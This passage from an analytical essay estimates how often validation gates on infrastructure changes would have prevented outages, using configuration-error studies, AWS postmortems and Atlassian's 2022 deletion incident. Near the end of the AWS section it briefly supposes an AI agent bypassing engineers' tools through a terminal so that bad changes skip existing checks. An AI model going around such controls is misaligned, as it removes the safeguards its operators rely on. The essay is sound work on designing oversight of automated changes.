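PCheck missed errors when it couldn't determine the other values the code needed, such as those from users' requests, or when it couldn't run the code safely. Xu and colleagues also note that a short check won't reveal a setting that slowly uses up memory, and that PCheck raises no alarm if backups go to the wrong file, because the software reports no error. They excluded software bugs triggered by valid settings. The 76% catch rate therefore covers only bad values that eventually produce an error, and the rate for all harmful configuration changes would be lower.

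*Testing Configuration Changes in Context to Prevent Production Failures* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) included those bugs. Large software projects already have thousands of tests, which normally run with default settings or with values fixed in the test. The researchers adapted these tests to run with whatever setting an engineer wants to deploy. In one example, an engineer switches on a security check in Hadoop, a system for storing and processing data. The new value, "true", is valid, but it activates code with an undiscovered bug. The existing test fails with that value, so the engineer would learn of the problem before deployment.

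They reproduced 64 failures that users of five open-source systems had reported. The table below shows their results by cause and the verdict the gates would probably give for each cause.

| Cause | Failures | Caught by adapted tests | Caught after manual rewriting | Most likely gate verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupt configuration file | 3 | 3 | 3 | Stopped by A |
| Value of the wrong type | 3 | 3 | 3 | Stopped by A |
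| Value out of range | 12 | 11 | 12 | Stopped by A if someone declared the range |
| Wrong meaning, such as a missing file or bad address | 22 | 16 | 22 | Stopped only by C, at best |
| Conflict between settings | 10 | 7 | 10 | Stopped only by C |
| Too few resources | 1 | 1 | 1 | Stopped only by C |
| Valid setting that exposes a bug | 13 | 10 | 11 | Accepted |
| Total | 64 | 51 (80%) | 62 (97%) | |

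The two failures that remained came from a faulty script and a piece of code that no existing test ran.

Sun and colleagues compared these results with two earlier tools. They credited a type checker with 3 of the 64 failures and PCheck with 41, and neither with any of the 13 bugs. They didn't run either tool, but assumed that each would catch everything it could in principle. Even with that assumption, the type checker's figure looks strict, because they counted only values of the wrong type, whereas the type-inferring tool in the PCheck experiment could also report some unusable files.

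Gate A would catch 6 to 18 of these failures, or 9% to 28%, depending on how many of the correct ranges someone had declared. In one failure, a user of the database HBase set a value to 2 when it should have been between 0 and 1. The software's developers had not written a check for this, but any form with that range would have rejected the value. If the same shares held for Google's configuration pushes, which triggered 31% of its outages, Gate A would have prevented 3% to 9% of all outages. The estimate from Yin and colleagues' data was 5% to 9%.

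The low end may be closer to the truth at large companies. Sun and colleagues, who had analysed hundreds of configuration incidents, say trivial mistakes such as typos rarely cause them, because companies already review and validate changes.

### What these checks cost

PCheck takes less than a second, which would be fast enough for an agent to use during an outage. The adapted tests are slower. On configuration files from public software packages, they took under two minutes for two of the five systems but 37 and 48 minutes for two others, even with the slowest tests excluded. A company that makes thousands of configuration changes an hour could hardly test every change this way.

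False alarms are harder to assess. Xu and colleagues ran PCheck on 830 configuration files from mailing lists and technical forums. It reported 282 errors that they considered real and gave false alarms for only three settings. Adrian Colyer, in a blog post also called *Early detection of configuration errors to reduce failure damage*, doubts that all 282 were errors. Many of the flagged settings were valid in form and probably worked on their original machines, but referred to files or addresses that the test machine didn't have.

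The same doubt applies to Sun and colleagues' report of no false alarms. Their tests rejected 85 of 537 values, but 76 of those 85 were correct in their original setting. They failed because the test machine lacked certain files, addresses or ports, or because the tests came from a newer version of the software. For research purposes, it may be fair to count these rejections as successfully detected mismatches, but a gate that ran its checks on the wrong machine would block many good changes.

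### Emulating a whole network

Networks need a different kind of trial run, since a change to one router can affect traffic far away. They are also particularly vulnerable when someone changes their configuration, according to earlier work cited in *Towards Accessible Model-Free Verification* (Krentsel, Ye and colleagues, 2025). A network "verifier" is usually a program that uses the configuration files to calculate where traffic would go. It can find a route that leads nowhere or runs in a circle. But it uses a model of how routers behave, so it can't find router software bugs that the model leaves out.

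An emulator gets around this by running the manufacturer's actual software on virtual machines. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2017) describe the best-known one, Microsoft's CrystalNet. They write that faulty devices, buggy device software, configuration errors, untested management tools and human error can quickly cause large outages. Verification is suited to the configuration errors. Emulation can also expose software bugs and test the management tools, but neither method can stop a device from breaking. According to Data Center Knowledge, Microsoft's engineers used CrystalNet to test their tools and scripts before moving data centres to new regional networks, and found more than 50 bugs, several of which could have caused an outage.

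ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, built a similar emulator called Crescent. Gao, Abhashkumar and colleagues report a "significant reduction" in incidents caused by changes over three and a half years of use. Nobody had documented many of the manufacturer-specific quirks behind the company's earlier incidents or encountered them on the live network, so it is hard to see how anyone could have written rules against them.

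In *MirrorNet*, Miao, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe a more recent emulator from the Chinese company Tencent. They say that CrystalNet works from a fixed map of the network and leaves out real traffic. MirrorNet records changes in both the map and the traffic, so engineers can recreate the network as it stood at any second in the past and try a change on it.

One of their cases shows why a company might want emulation as well as staged rollout. Tencent's long-distance network consists of several parallel networks, called planes, and engineers normally test a change on one plane before repeating it on the others. A procedure for taking planes out of service worked on the first three but caused substantial data loss on the fourth, where a configuration bug had left one router sending traffic by a different method. Miao and colleagues say that testing on an emulated copy of every plane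 avoids this problem, and that nearly all network changes now succeed. But their account, like those of CrystalNet and Crescent, doesn't give the share of past incidents that the emulator would have caught, so it can't be compared with the other results.

### Catch rates from reading to running

The remaining studies can be arranged by how much of the real system each check runs.

| What the check does | Study | Caught | Basis |
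|---|---|---|---|
| Compares the value with an inferred type | Sun and colleagues | 3 of 64 (5%) | Assumed |
| Compares the value with an inferred type | Xu and colleagues | 26 of 58 (45%) | Run |
| Runs the code that uses the value | Sun and colleagues | 41 of 64 (64%) | Assumed |
| Runs the code that uses the value | Xu and colleagues | 44 of 58 (76%) | Run |
| Runs the software's own tests with the value | Sun and colleagues | 51 of 64 (80%) | Run |
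| Tries the change on a separate copy of the site | Nagaraja and colleagues | 17 of 42 (40%) | Judged |
| Sends real requests to the changed server | Nagaraja and colleagues | 28 of 42 (67%) | Run, except for two mistakes |
| Tests the live service | Oppenheimer and colleagues | 26 of 40 (65%) | Judged |

Within each sample that allows a comparison, checks catch a larger share of failures the closer they come to real execution. Comparisons between samples mean little because the failures differ so much. For example, the type-inferring tool did far better in Xu and colleagues' sample partly because a third of the errors there involved type, format or permitted options.

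The increase is also expected, because proposals with identical records can have different effects. The clearest case is the 13 valid settings that exposed bugs. A tool that checks only values catches none of them, while the unmodified software tests catch 10.

These results are rather discouraging for the gate, because most of the high catch rates come from effect checks, while Gates A and B check only the proposal, apart from looking up facts such as the number of servers. But the cap on removals would have stopped shutdowns that no test of a repaired server would have flagged, so the two kinds of check aren't interchangeable.

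### The hindsight objection

All these counts start from failures whose outcome the researchers already knew. Once somebody knows how an outage happened, the rule that would have stopped it looks obvious, even though it was one of a huge number that someone might have written beforehand. Alluxio, one of the systems in Sun and colleagues' study, has 515 settings, so 132,355 pairs of settings could in principle conflict. Nobody can write a rule for each pair, and there is no way to tell in advance which few matter.

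In one example from Sun and colleagues, HBase failed when they lowered the number of threads (tasks the program can work on at once) for its web pages from 10 to 5. HBase relies on another program, Jetty, which needed six threads on that machine and might need a different number on another. HBase's documentation didn't mention this requirement. A rule requiring at least six threads is easy to write after the failure, but an engineer would have had no particular reason to think of it before.

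Oppenheimer and colleagues were aware of the problem and tried to credit only reasonable uses of each technique. They considered it reasonable to replay past user requests after a software change, but didn't credit a test that happened to use the one bizarre combination of inputs that triggered the failure. The policy is sensible, but the people applying it still knew what had gone wrong, so I would treat their 26 of 40 as the least certain number in the table.

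The objection is weaker against a tool whose method is fixed before anyone looks at the failures. The PCheck experiment covered 58 errors and Sun and colleagues' study covered 64 failures, and each used one procedure for all its cases instead of a rule written for each one. Sun and colleagues also used only tests from the software version in which the failure had occurred. One of the two failures they missed was a bug in ZooKeeper, a program that coordinates groups of servers. A later version of ZooKeeper includes a test that catches this bug, but they didn't count that test because it didn't exist at the time.

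The 97% catch rate still depends partly on hindsight. The researchers raised it from 80% by rewriting tests by hand for 11 failures they had already studied. The changes were small, and in nine cases they only removed a fixed value from the test. But an engineer who didn't know about the failures might not have chosen those tests to rewrite, so 80% is the safer figure.

Another way to reduce the problem is to test on mistakes that nobody selected for having caused a failure. *ConfErr* (Keller, Upadhyaya and Candea, 2008) generates artificial configuration errors from psychological models of how people slip, such as hitting a neighbouring key or copying a line into the wrong section. Before any rewriting, Sun and colleagues' tests caught 72% of 1,055 artificial errors, compared with 80% of the real wrong settings in their sample. The drop is modest, and about a quarter of the artificial errors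 they missed had no visible effect.

Nagaraja and colleagues also tested their validation step in new sessions. Seven students, none of whom had already done the same task without validation, made nine mistakes in eight sessions, and validation caught six. It caught the same proportion in the replays, though nine mistakes are too few to prove much. One student gave up after spending 35 minutes trying to get a server to pass validation, because the check showed that something was wrong but not what.

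Gate B's standing rules have some of the same protection because their wording doesn't depend on any particular outage. But the cap on removals still needs a number. A cap of one half would have allowed the operator to shut down three of the six servers, while a cap of one third would have blocked the last command. If someone chooses between these caps after reading about that outage, the cap becomes a hindsight rule.

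## Two counts: Amazon's list of major outages and the outages of November 2026

Anyone looking for outages that a gate would have stopped can find some, so this section tests the standing rules on postmortems chosen from two existing lists, neither compiled with gates in mind. AWS publishes a summary of every event that meets its own stated threshold. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026), a post on the blog Surfing Complexity, lists nine outages that reached the press between 12 and 17 November 2026.

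### What gets onto Amazon's list

AWS promises to publish a summary when a problem has a "broad and significant customer impact". The problem must also make a large share of management requests fail, affect a large share of a service's infrastructure, or result from a total power failure or a significant network failure. In July 2026, its list of these summaries covered 18 events, the first from April 2011 and the last from October 2025.

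This threshold probably makes the gate look slightly less effective, because it explicitly includes power failures, which no gate can prevent. AWS also has some discretion over what counts as "significant". It commits to keeping each summary for only five years, so some old ones may be missing, although several from 2011 and 2012 are still there. The list is useful because its summaries often trace an outage minute by minute, whereas Amazon's ordinary notices almost never give a cause.

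One event on the list has the wrong year. AWS dates a power failure in its EU West region to 7 August 2014, but its *Summary of the Amazon EC2, Amazon EBS, and Amazon RDS Service Event* mentions "Friday, August 5th". That date fell on a Friday in 2011 and a Tuesday in 2014, so the event almost certainly happened in 2011. The correction doesn't affect the totals.

### The 18 events and their verdicts

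As before, an outage counts toward the weakest gate that would have stopped the change. "Doubtful" marks events where it is debatable whether a change set off the outage. The São Paulo event of December 2013 and the June 2014 event at SimpleDB, an Amazon database service, have no verdict in this count, so the totals cover only the other 16.

| Date and place | Trigger | Change proposed? | Verdict | Reason |
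|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April 2011, Virginia | Engineers moved traffic onto a network too small for it | Yes | Stopped only by C | The destination was valid but wrong |
| 7 August 2011, Ireland | A transformer failed, and some generators did not connect | No | No proposed change | Power |
| 29 June 2012, Virginia | A storm cut the power, and generators failed | No | No proposed change | Power |
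| 22 October 2012, Virginia | A server broke, which exposed a memory bug elsewhere | No (doubtful) | No proposed change | The broken server came first |
| 24 December 2012, Virginia | A maintenance job deleted load-balancer data | Yes | Stopped by B | Nobody else had approved the deletion |
| 17 December 2013, São Paulo | Not coded | | | |
| 13 June 2014, Virginia | Not coded | | | |
| 20 September 2015, Virginia | A brief network fault overloaded a database's internal directory | No | No proposed change | Overload |
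| 4 June 2016, Sydney | Severe weather cut the power | No | No proposed change | Power |
| 28 February 2017, Virginia | A command with a wrong input removed too many servers | Yes | Stopped by B | It exceeded any sensible cap on removals |
| 22 November 2018, Seoul | An update dropped the minimum number of servers | Yes | Stopped only by C | The software allowed the setting to be absent |
| 23 August 2019, Tokyo | A control system failed, and servers overheated | No | No proposed change | Cooling |
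| 25 November 2020, Virginia | New servers pushed the whole group past a limit | Yes | Stopped only by C | No standing rule restricts additions |
| 2 September 2021, Tokyo | Customer traffic set off a bug in network devices | No (doubtful) | No proposed change | The new software was months old |
| 7 December 2021, Virginia | Automated scaling set off a surge of connections | Yes (doubtful) | Accepted | The request could not show how other programs would react |
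| 13 June 2023, Virginia | Automatic scaling passed a size that exposed a bug | Yes (doubtful) | Stopped only by C | A size limit would have caught it |
| 30 July 2024, Virginia | A routine deployment confused the system that shares out work | Yes | Accepted | The deployment itself was correct |
| 19 October 2025, Virginia | Automation applied an outdated plan of network addresses | Yes | Stopped only by C | The plan was valid but no longer current |

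Power or cooling failures started four of the events. In June 2012, AWS had cancelled all changes in the region because of storm warnings, but one data centre still lost power when its generators could not supply a stable voltage (AWS, 2012). In Sydney, AWS found that the backup system had drained its stored energy into the failing grid. The 2019 Tokyo event was a cooling failure, according to AWS's update in Elastic's *AWS Network connectivity issues within ap-northeast-1*.

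The September 2015 outage was an overload. After a short network fault, many storage servers simultaneously requested lists of the data assigned to them from an internal directory. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, heavy customer use of a new feature had made these lists so long that the responses arrived too late. The servers then took themselves out of service and kept sending requests.

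Two of the four doubtful events began during automatic scaling. In December 2021, AWS (2021) reports, an automated process was adding capacity to one service when a large number of programs on an internal network unexpectedly opened so many connections that they overwhelmed the equipment linking that network to the main one. In June 2023, the group of servers that receives requests for Lambda, which runs customers' code on demand, was growing with the day's normal traffic. According to AWS (2023), it passed a size that no such group had reached before, which exposed an old bug. The count treats both steps as changes, although nobody proposed them by hand, because a gate can examine a script's request to add servers as easily as an engineer's.

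It does not treat the other two that way. In October 2012 a server that collected maintenance data broke, and engineers replaced it and updated its address. AWS (2012) later found that the update had not reached every internal directory, so some storage servers kept trying to contact the failed server, and a bug made these attempts use up their memory. The update itself was correct, and if a gate had rejected it, even more servers would have kept trying to contact the failed one. In September 2021, AWS (2021) traced a failure in Tokyo to network software that it had first installed eight months earlier. A rare kind of customer traffic had triggered a bug in the software.

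One of the clear changes was made in April 2011, when engineers upgrading a network had to move traffic off one router. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 and Amazon RDS Service Disruption* (2011), they sent it to a backup network with much less capacity when they should have sent it to a second router on the same network. Both destinations existed, so a simple type check would have allowed either. A rule comparing the traffic with the capacity of its destination would have caught the error, but it isn't among the five standing rules.

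The July 2024 deployment had nothing wrong with it. It updated Kinesis, a service for moving streams of data, by taking each server out of service, changing it, checking its health and putting it back. One group of servers handled an unusually large number of streams that each carried very little data. The system that distributes work assigned too many of these streams to a few servers, whose status reports became so long that they arrived late. According to AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Data Streams Service Event in Northern Virginia* (2024), the system then treated healthy servers as failed and began redistributing their work, which overloaded another component. Errors began more than five hours after the deployment started.

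In October 2025, an automated component applied an outdated plan because it had checked the plan's age only once, at the start. In its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2025), AWS promises additional protections against applying incorrect plans. These protections would be hindsight rules.

### February 2017: a valid command with a wrong number of servers

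Many websites keep their images and files on S3, Amazon's storage service. On the morning of 28 February 2017, S3's billing system was running slowly. An authorised engineer, following an established playbook, entered a command to remove a few servers from a subsystem that billing used. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon S3 Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia* (2017) says that one input was wrong and the command removed more servers than intended.

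Some of those servers supported two other subsystems, one that records where every stored object is and one that finds room for new objects. Both needed a full restart, which AWS had not done in its larger regions for many years. S3 took more than four hours to return to normal. For the first two hours, AWS could not update the individual entries on its public status page, because the update tool depended on S3.

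Gate A would have let the command through. AWS doesn't say which input was wrong, but its tool acted on it, so it was presumably the right kind of value. The engineer had permission, and a playbook existed. Of the five standing rules, only the cap on removals would have helped.

Even then, the cap must apply to each subsystem, not only to the service as a whole. Suppose, with invented numbers, that S3 had 50,000 servers in the region, that 1,000 of them ran the subsystem that records locations, and that the command removed 400 of those. That is 0.8% of S3's servers but 40% of the subsystem's. A 5% cap on the whole service would allow the command, while a 5% cap on each subsystem would block it. The verifier would need a current list of which servers support which subsystems. The engineer was apparently mistaken about this, at least for the servers the command selected.

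AWS's fix was a rule of this type. The tool now blocks any removal that would take a subsystem below its minimum required capacity, and it removes servers more slowly. The verdict is "stopped by B" rather than Gate C, even though AWS wrote the rule after the outage, because a limit on removals is an ordinary precaution and a company running a service of this size has to know roughly how many servers each part needs. This verdict assumes that AWS would have set a sensible limit, which is uncertain because AWS had designed S3 to survive losing a lot of capacity and might have allowed large removals.

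### December 2012: a maintenance job on the wrong data

A load balancer spreads incoming requests over several servers. On 24 December 2012 a developer ran a maintenance process that deleted part of the data AWS used to manage its customers' load balancers. AWS's *Summary of the December 24, 2012 Amazon ELB Service Event* (2012) says the developer ran it on production data by mistake and didn't notice.

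The load balancers already running kept working until the management system, which no longer had the information it needed, tried to change them. Engineers were puzzled for hours because customers could create new load balancers but not manage existing ones. At the worst point, 6.8% of running load balancers had problems, and AWS did not declare the service normal until the next day.

AWS normally requires approval each time somebody wants access to production data of this kind, but for this service it had mistakenly given a few developers permanent access. AWS says that requiring approval for each access "would have prevented the ELB state data from being deleted", which makes this the clearest case for Gate B in the list.

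Two of the standing rules might have applied. The first requires a second person to approve a deletion, but it works only if the proposal shows that something will be deleted, and a request to "run the monthly maintenance job" might not show that. The third rule compares the environment named in the proposal with the credentials in use. If the developer meant to work on a test copy, the form would have named the test copy while the credentials belonged to production, and the verifier would have rejected the request without relying on anyone to notice the mismatch.

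That would be an advantage, because a second person can miss things. In August 2011, shortly before the power failure in Ireland, an AWS program wrongly listed some blocks of customers' backup data for deletion. A later run noticed the conflict and marked the blocks for investigation. One engineer had to check for such marks before the deletion, and another had to approve the result. According to AWS, the engineers missed the error and the deletion went ahead. AWS treats this as separate from the outage, so it isn't in the count, but the first standing rule still failed in practice.

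### November 2018: a missing setting in Seoul

Computers use DNS, the Internet's directory service, to turn names into numeric addresses. In each region, AWS runs servers that answer DNS queries from its customers' machines. For 84 minutes on 22 November 2018, customers' machines in Seoul could not reliably look up names.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon EC2 DNS Resolution Issues in the Asia Pacific* (2018) traces this to an update that accidentally removed the setting for the minimum number of healthy servers. The software fell back on a very low default without reporting an error, so the number of servers in service dropped until queries began to fail.

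Gate A would have caught this only if the form marked the minimum as required, because a blank would then fail the type check and the update would never run. But the software had a default for this setting, so its designers evidently considered it optional. A form based on the software would probably mark it as optional too, and the count is based on that assumption.

The cap on removals would not have stopped this outage either if the gate examined only the update. The proposed update removed one line of configuration and no servers, and software took the servers out afterwards. If the gate also examined what that software did, the cap would probably have stopped the removals. AWS made two repairs. It limited how many healthy servers can leave service each hour, and it added a check, which it calls "semantic configuration validation", that the result of every such update leaves enough servers.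 That check is a hindsight rule about the proposal, so the verdict is "stopped only by C".

After the S3 outage, AWS announced that it was checking its other tools for similar safeguards. The Seoul outage came 21 months later. The Seoul system had a safeguard, but it was a setting, and the faulty update deleted it.

### November 2020: a few servers too many

Kinesis has a front-end group of many thousands of servers that receive and route requests. Each server keeps one thread open for each of the others, and needs more threads for its other work. The operating system limits how many threads each server can have.

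For example, suppose the limit is 10,000 threads, other work takes 500, and the group has 9,450 servers. Each server then uses 9,949 threads and everything works. If 60 servers are added, an increase of 0.6%, every server needs 10,009. The numbers are invented, but AWS's *Summary of the Amazon Kinesis Event in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2020) explains the outage of 25 November 2020 in this way. A "relatively small addition of capacity" took all the servers past the limit, so they could no longer complete their maps of where to send requests.

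None of the standing rules would have blocked the change, because the cap applies to removals. A cap on additions would have seemed unnatural, since adding servers is usually safe. Even during the outage, engineers at Cognito, an AWS sign-in service that was disrupted because it relied on Kinesis, responded by adding capacity, and it helped for a while.

Amazon's engineers are unlikely to have written a rule beforehand that the number of servers after the addition, plus the threads needed for other work, must stay below the limit. The rule is easy to state in hindsight, but even during the outage they took from 5:15 a.m., when the alarms began, until 9:39 to identify the cause. Until then, their leading theory was a shortage of memory.

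Staged rollout might not have helped much either. The first alarm came almost an hour and a half after AWS finished adding the servers at 3:47 a.m., partly because existing servers take up to an hour to detect new ones. A 15-minute health check after each step, as in kanaria007's example, could have passed every time. Since all the servers reach the limit at nearly the same point, no small group fails early enough to serve as a warning. AWS chose to use fewer, larger servers, set alarms on thread use, and divide the servers into groups that stay within a tested size.

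### Totals, and how little 16 events can support

Nine of the 16 coded events, or 56%, began with a proposed change. Google's figure for pushes was 68%, a difference well within the uncertainty of such a small sample. The table shows how many each gate would have stopped, including those that weaker gates would also have stopped.

| Gate | Events stopped | Share of 16 events | 95% interval | Share of 9 changes | 95% interval |
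|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0% | 0 to 21% | 0% | 0 to 34% |
| B | 2 | 12.5% | 2 to 38% | 22% | 3 to 60% |
| C | 7 | 44% | 20 to 70% | 78% | 40 to 97% |

By the formula, Gate B would have prevented 9/16 × 2/9, or 12.5%, of the outages if the verifier always worked and nobody bypassed it. With the one in ten chance of failure from the earlier example, this falls to 11%. Seven of the nine changes were well-formed but wrong.

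The 95% confidence interval is the range of underlying rates compatible with the result. If Gate B stopped 38% of outages like these, it would stop two or fewer in a group of 16 only 2.5% of the time, so higher rates are implausible. The interval is very wide. Narrowing it to five percentage points either side would take about 170 outages, which would take AWS more than a century at its present pace.

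Even this is optimistic, because the calculation treats the events as independent draws from one pool of possible outages, but AWS repairs the cause of each outage, which makes the next one different. Both outages that Gate B would have stopped happened before 2018. The standing rules would have stopped none of the seven since the Seoul event, perhaps because AWS now applies such rules more thoroughly, though it could also be luck. If two such events were placed at random among 16, both would fall among the first nine 30% of the time.

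Gate A's count of zero doesn't contradict the earlier estimate, based on figures from Google and from Yin and colleagues, that type checks would stop 5% to 9% of outages. At those rates, type checks would stop about one outage in a sample of 16 on average, and none in 22% to 44% of such samples.

### The same count with the doubts decided differently

Several verdicts could reasonably go the other way. Gate A would have stopped the Seoul outage if its form had required the missing setting, and the April 2011 outage if its form had offered only routers on the correct network. Gate B would also have stopped the October 2025 outage if its cap had counted the address records that vanished along with the outdated plan.

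The gate might not have prevented the outages of 2012 and 2017. The 2012 maintenance job might have passed as routine work on production data, and AWS might have set its cap too loosely in 2017. In that case, only rules written after the outages would have stopped them.

| How the doubts are decided | Changes among the 16 | Gate A | Gate B | Gate C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As in the main count | 9 | 0 | 2 (12.5%) | 7 (44%) |
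| Verdicts in the gate's favour | 9 | 2 (12.5%) | 5 (31%) | 7 (44%) |
| Verdicts against the gate | 9 | 0 | 0 | 7 (44%) |
| All four doubtful triggers are changes | 11 | 0 | 2 (12.5%) | 7 (44%) |
| None of the four is a change | 7 | 0 | 2 (12.5%) | 6 (38%) |

The definition of a change hardly affects the result, because the gate would have accepted most of the doubtful changes anyway. The details of the form and the cap matter much more, moving the share of outages Gate B would have stopped from zero to almost a third. If the two uncoded events were also outages that Gate B would have stopped, its highest total would be 7 of 18, or 39%. Gate C's total varies less, but the Kinesis case shows how much it depends on hindsight.

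### Nine outages in one week of November 2026

Hochstein's list is recent and covers airlines, banks and government as well as technology companies. But he compiled it only days after the outages, when most of the organisations had published very little about them.

| Date in November | Organisation | Reported trigger | Did a change start it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Microsoft 365 | Microsoft gave customers a detailed preliminary report, which Hochstein left for a later post | Not settled by the list |
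| 13 | US Federal Aviation Administration | A new router in Arkansas, as a working hypothesis | Probably |
| 13 | Workday | Services at a recovery site wrote to production databases | Probably |
| 13 | Anthropic | None | Unknown |
| 16 | United Airlines | None | Unknown |
| 16 | JPMorgan Chase | A software bug in the bank's own hardware systems | Unknown |
| 17 | National Security Agency | A software patch | Yes |
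| 17 | Apple | An internal update | Yes |
| 17 | Marriott | None | Unknown |

Four of the nine outages probably or certainly began with a change. On a strict reading, the verdict is still "cannot tell" for all nine, because the list gives no details of what anyone submitted, who approved it or how widely it was rolled out at once.

Three of them can be classified on a looser reading. The patch and the internal update were presumably code releases, which a gate accepts unless they break a standing rule. It seems Gate B would have stopped the Workday outage. A recovery site is a standby copy of a service, and if its programs declared themselves part of that copy while holding credentials for production, the third standing rule would have caught the mismatch. The other six outages remain "cannot tell", so a gate could have prevented anywhere from 11% (one of nine) to 78% (seven of nine) of these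 outages.

In the aviation case, the agency's network was receiving 1,000 connection attempts every four or five seconds, and flights stopped nationwide. If the router triggered this, the request to install it may have been ordinary, or it may have included an address that a type check would have refused. The reported facts are not enough to tell which.

According to press reports, Wall Street executives and the National Security Agency (NSA) told Congress that the outages were connected with work to fix security vulnerabilities. Hochstein looked into this popular explanation and found explicit reporting of it for only one of the nine outages, the NSA's own. The agency's classified internal network had slowed because of a patch for flaws in PHP, a programming language used for websites, that had become known the month before.

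One outage did begin with a security patch, but the reports don't establish that anyone rushed it, or that patches caused any of the other eight. They don't rule that out, since Apple's "internal update" could have been a security patch and three organisations gave no cause. Hochstein notes that, according to the reporting, none of the incidents was a cyberattack.

If hurried patches turned out to be a common cause, a gate could refuse those that had no rollback plan or fell outside the permitted window. But an urgent security fix is the sort of change engineers would use the emergency override for.

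### Why published outages contain so few malformed changes

Type checks would have stopped none of the 16 AWS events. They could still be useful, because the list leaves out any bad changes that AWS's existing checks caught.

Suppose a company's engineers attempt 1,000 bad changes, of which 600 are malformed and 400 are well-formed but wrong. The company's existing checks are good at catching malformed changes and poor at catching well-formed ones that are wrong. Every bad change that gets through causes an outage.

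| | Malformed | Valid but wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad changes attempted | 600 | 400 | 1,000 |
| Stopped by existing checks | 570 | 80 | 650 |
| Became outages | 30 | 320 | 350 |

Only 400 of the 1,000 bad changes were valid, but they caused 320 of the 350 outages, or 91%. The existing checks miss 80% of valid bad changes and 5% of the 600 malformed ones, so a valid mistake is 16 times as likely to get through.

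A perfect type check could have prevented at most 30 of the 350 outages in this company's postmortems, or 9%. That is the right figure for deciding whether to add another type check, but a very poor measure of the existing type checks, which had prevented 570 outages that nobody wrote about.

The AWS count has the same limitation, and AWS's account of the December 2012 outage is direct evidence of it. The load-balancer data lacked an approval rule that, AWS writes, was in use across all its services and "has prevented this sort of problem in the past". Those prevented problems are not on the list, which includes the December 2012 outage because the rule did not cover that data.

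Two of the nine changes on the list broke a standing rule, but we can't work out what share of all bad changes break one without knowing how often AWS's existing checks catch them. Suppose the checks let through 5% of rule-breaking changes and 80% of other bad changes. The nine outages would then imply about 40 rule-breaking changes and 9 others, so rule-breaking changes would be 82% of the bad changes but cause only 22% of the outages. Both pass rates are invented, and different ones would give a different answer.

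The share of outages a gate would prevent depends on how the AI agent makes its changes. If the agent in the invented company must use the engineers' tools and their checks, an extra type check prevents at most 9% of the outages. If it can bypass those tools through a terminal, all 1,000 bad changes become outages without a gate, and a gate that only repeats the company's old checks prevents 650 of them.

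## Single outages: what types would have stopped and what they would have accepted

Several verdicts in the counts so far depended on details of the form, such as whether it marked a setting as required. Six outages have reports detailed enough to show what each field contained. They aren't a sample, so a total of their verdicts would be meaningless. Three look like cases for a type check, because a value was missing or of the wrong kind. In the other three, nothing on the form looked wrong.

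Half of these outages happened at Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites. Hochstein (2026), in *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage*, calls its public incident reports the most detailed in the industry.

| Outage | Proposed change | Type checks (Gates A and B) | Standing rules (Gate B only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlassian, April 2022 | Delete an old app from customers' sites | Stop it if the field takes only app identifiers | Accept it |
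| Google Cloud, June 2025 | Update quota policies | Stop it if the form requires the blank fields | Accept it |
| Cloudflare, February 2026 | Delete address blocks that customers no longer want | Accept the deletions | Stop it if the deletions arrive as one list |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | Let database users see more table descriptions | Accept it | Accept it |
| Cloudflare, January 2026 | Stop announcing Bogotá's addresses from Miami | Accept it | Accept it |
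| Rogers, July 2022 | Delete a filter from a set of routers | Accept it | Accept it |

### Atlassian: one field for two kinds of identifier

Atlassian sells software that teams use to track work and write documents. Each customer has a site that holds all the Atlassian products it uses. By 2022 Atlassian had built the functions of an add-on app called Insight into one of those products and wanted to delete the old app wherever customers still had it. One team requested the deletion and another ran it. The first team was supposed to send the apps' identifiers but sent the sites' identifiers instead.

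According to Atlassian (2022), the interface behind the deletion script accepted both app and site identifiers and deleted whatever the identifier referred to, without a warning. The script ran for 23 minutes on the morning of 5 April and deleted 883 sites belonging to 775 customers. Some customers waited two weeks to get their sites back.

A second field was wrong. iTnews' *Atlassian blames outage on miscommunication and "faulty script"* quotes Atlassian's technology chief, Sri Viswanath, as saying that the team ran the script in the wrong mode.

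| Field | Value needed | Value sent | Would a type check reject it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operation | Delete | Delete | No |
| Identifiers | Those of the Insight apps | Those of the sites | Only if the field is for app identifiers alone |
| Mode | Mark for deletion | Delete permanently | No, the script permitted both |

Whether Gate A would have stopped this change depends on the second row. A typed action called "delete app" would normally have a field for an app identifier, and Gate A would have stopped the change by rejecting a site identifier there. This check was feasible, because Atlassian's interface could evidently distinguish the two kinds of identifier. But a company that puts a gate in front of an existing interface may well copy the interface's fields into the form. The field would then hold "a site or app identifier", and all 883 values would pass. The 2018 Seoul outage was counted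 on the assumption that the form was copied. On the same assumption, Gate A would have accepted this change.

The standing rules would have done little to stop Atlassian's deletion. The script had gone through peer review, which satisfies the rule on approving deletions, but the reviewers had checked only which interface it called and how, not the identifiers. The 775 customers affected were less than 0.4% of Atlassian's more than 200,000 cloud customers, so a cap on removals of 5% or even 1% would have let the deletion through. As for the rollback plan, Atlassian had backups and knew how to restore a single site. It had no way to restore hundreds at once, but a form that requires only the plan's identifier wouldn't reveal that.

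Atlassian had also done a trial run, in which the script ran on 30 sites and deleted only the Insight app, as intended. The team had collected the identifiers for those sites before the misunderstanding, and they were correct. The trial tested the script but not the new list of identifiers used in the second run, which contained the fault. Atlassian's test environment could not have exposed the fault either, because the identifiers did not exist there.

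Monitoring raised no alarm because a standard workflow deleted the sites. The first customer complained eight minutes after the script started. If the script ran at a steady pace, it had deleted about 300 sites by then.

Atlassian immediately blocked bulk deletions of sites. It also promised to make every deletion a "soft delete", which keeps the data recoverable for a set period. It would try each new kind of deletion on its own sites first and test the restoration beforehand. In a November update, Atlassian (2022) said it had reduced the number of services able to delete anything. None of these changes separates the two kinds of identifier. That may be sensible, because soft deletes also protect against mistakes that no type check would catch, such as sending the correct kind of identifier for the wrong customer.

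### Google Cloud: blank fields meet a two-week-old bug

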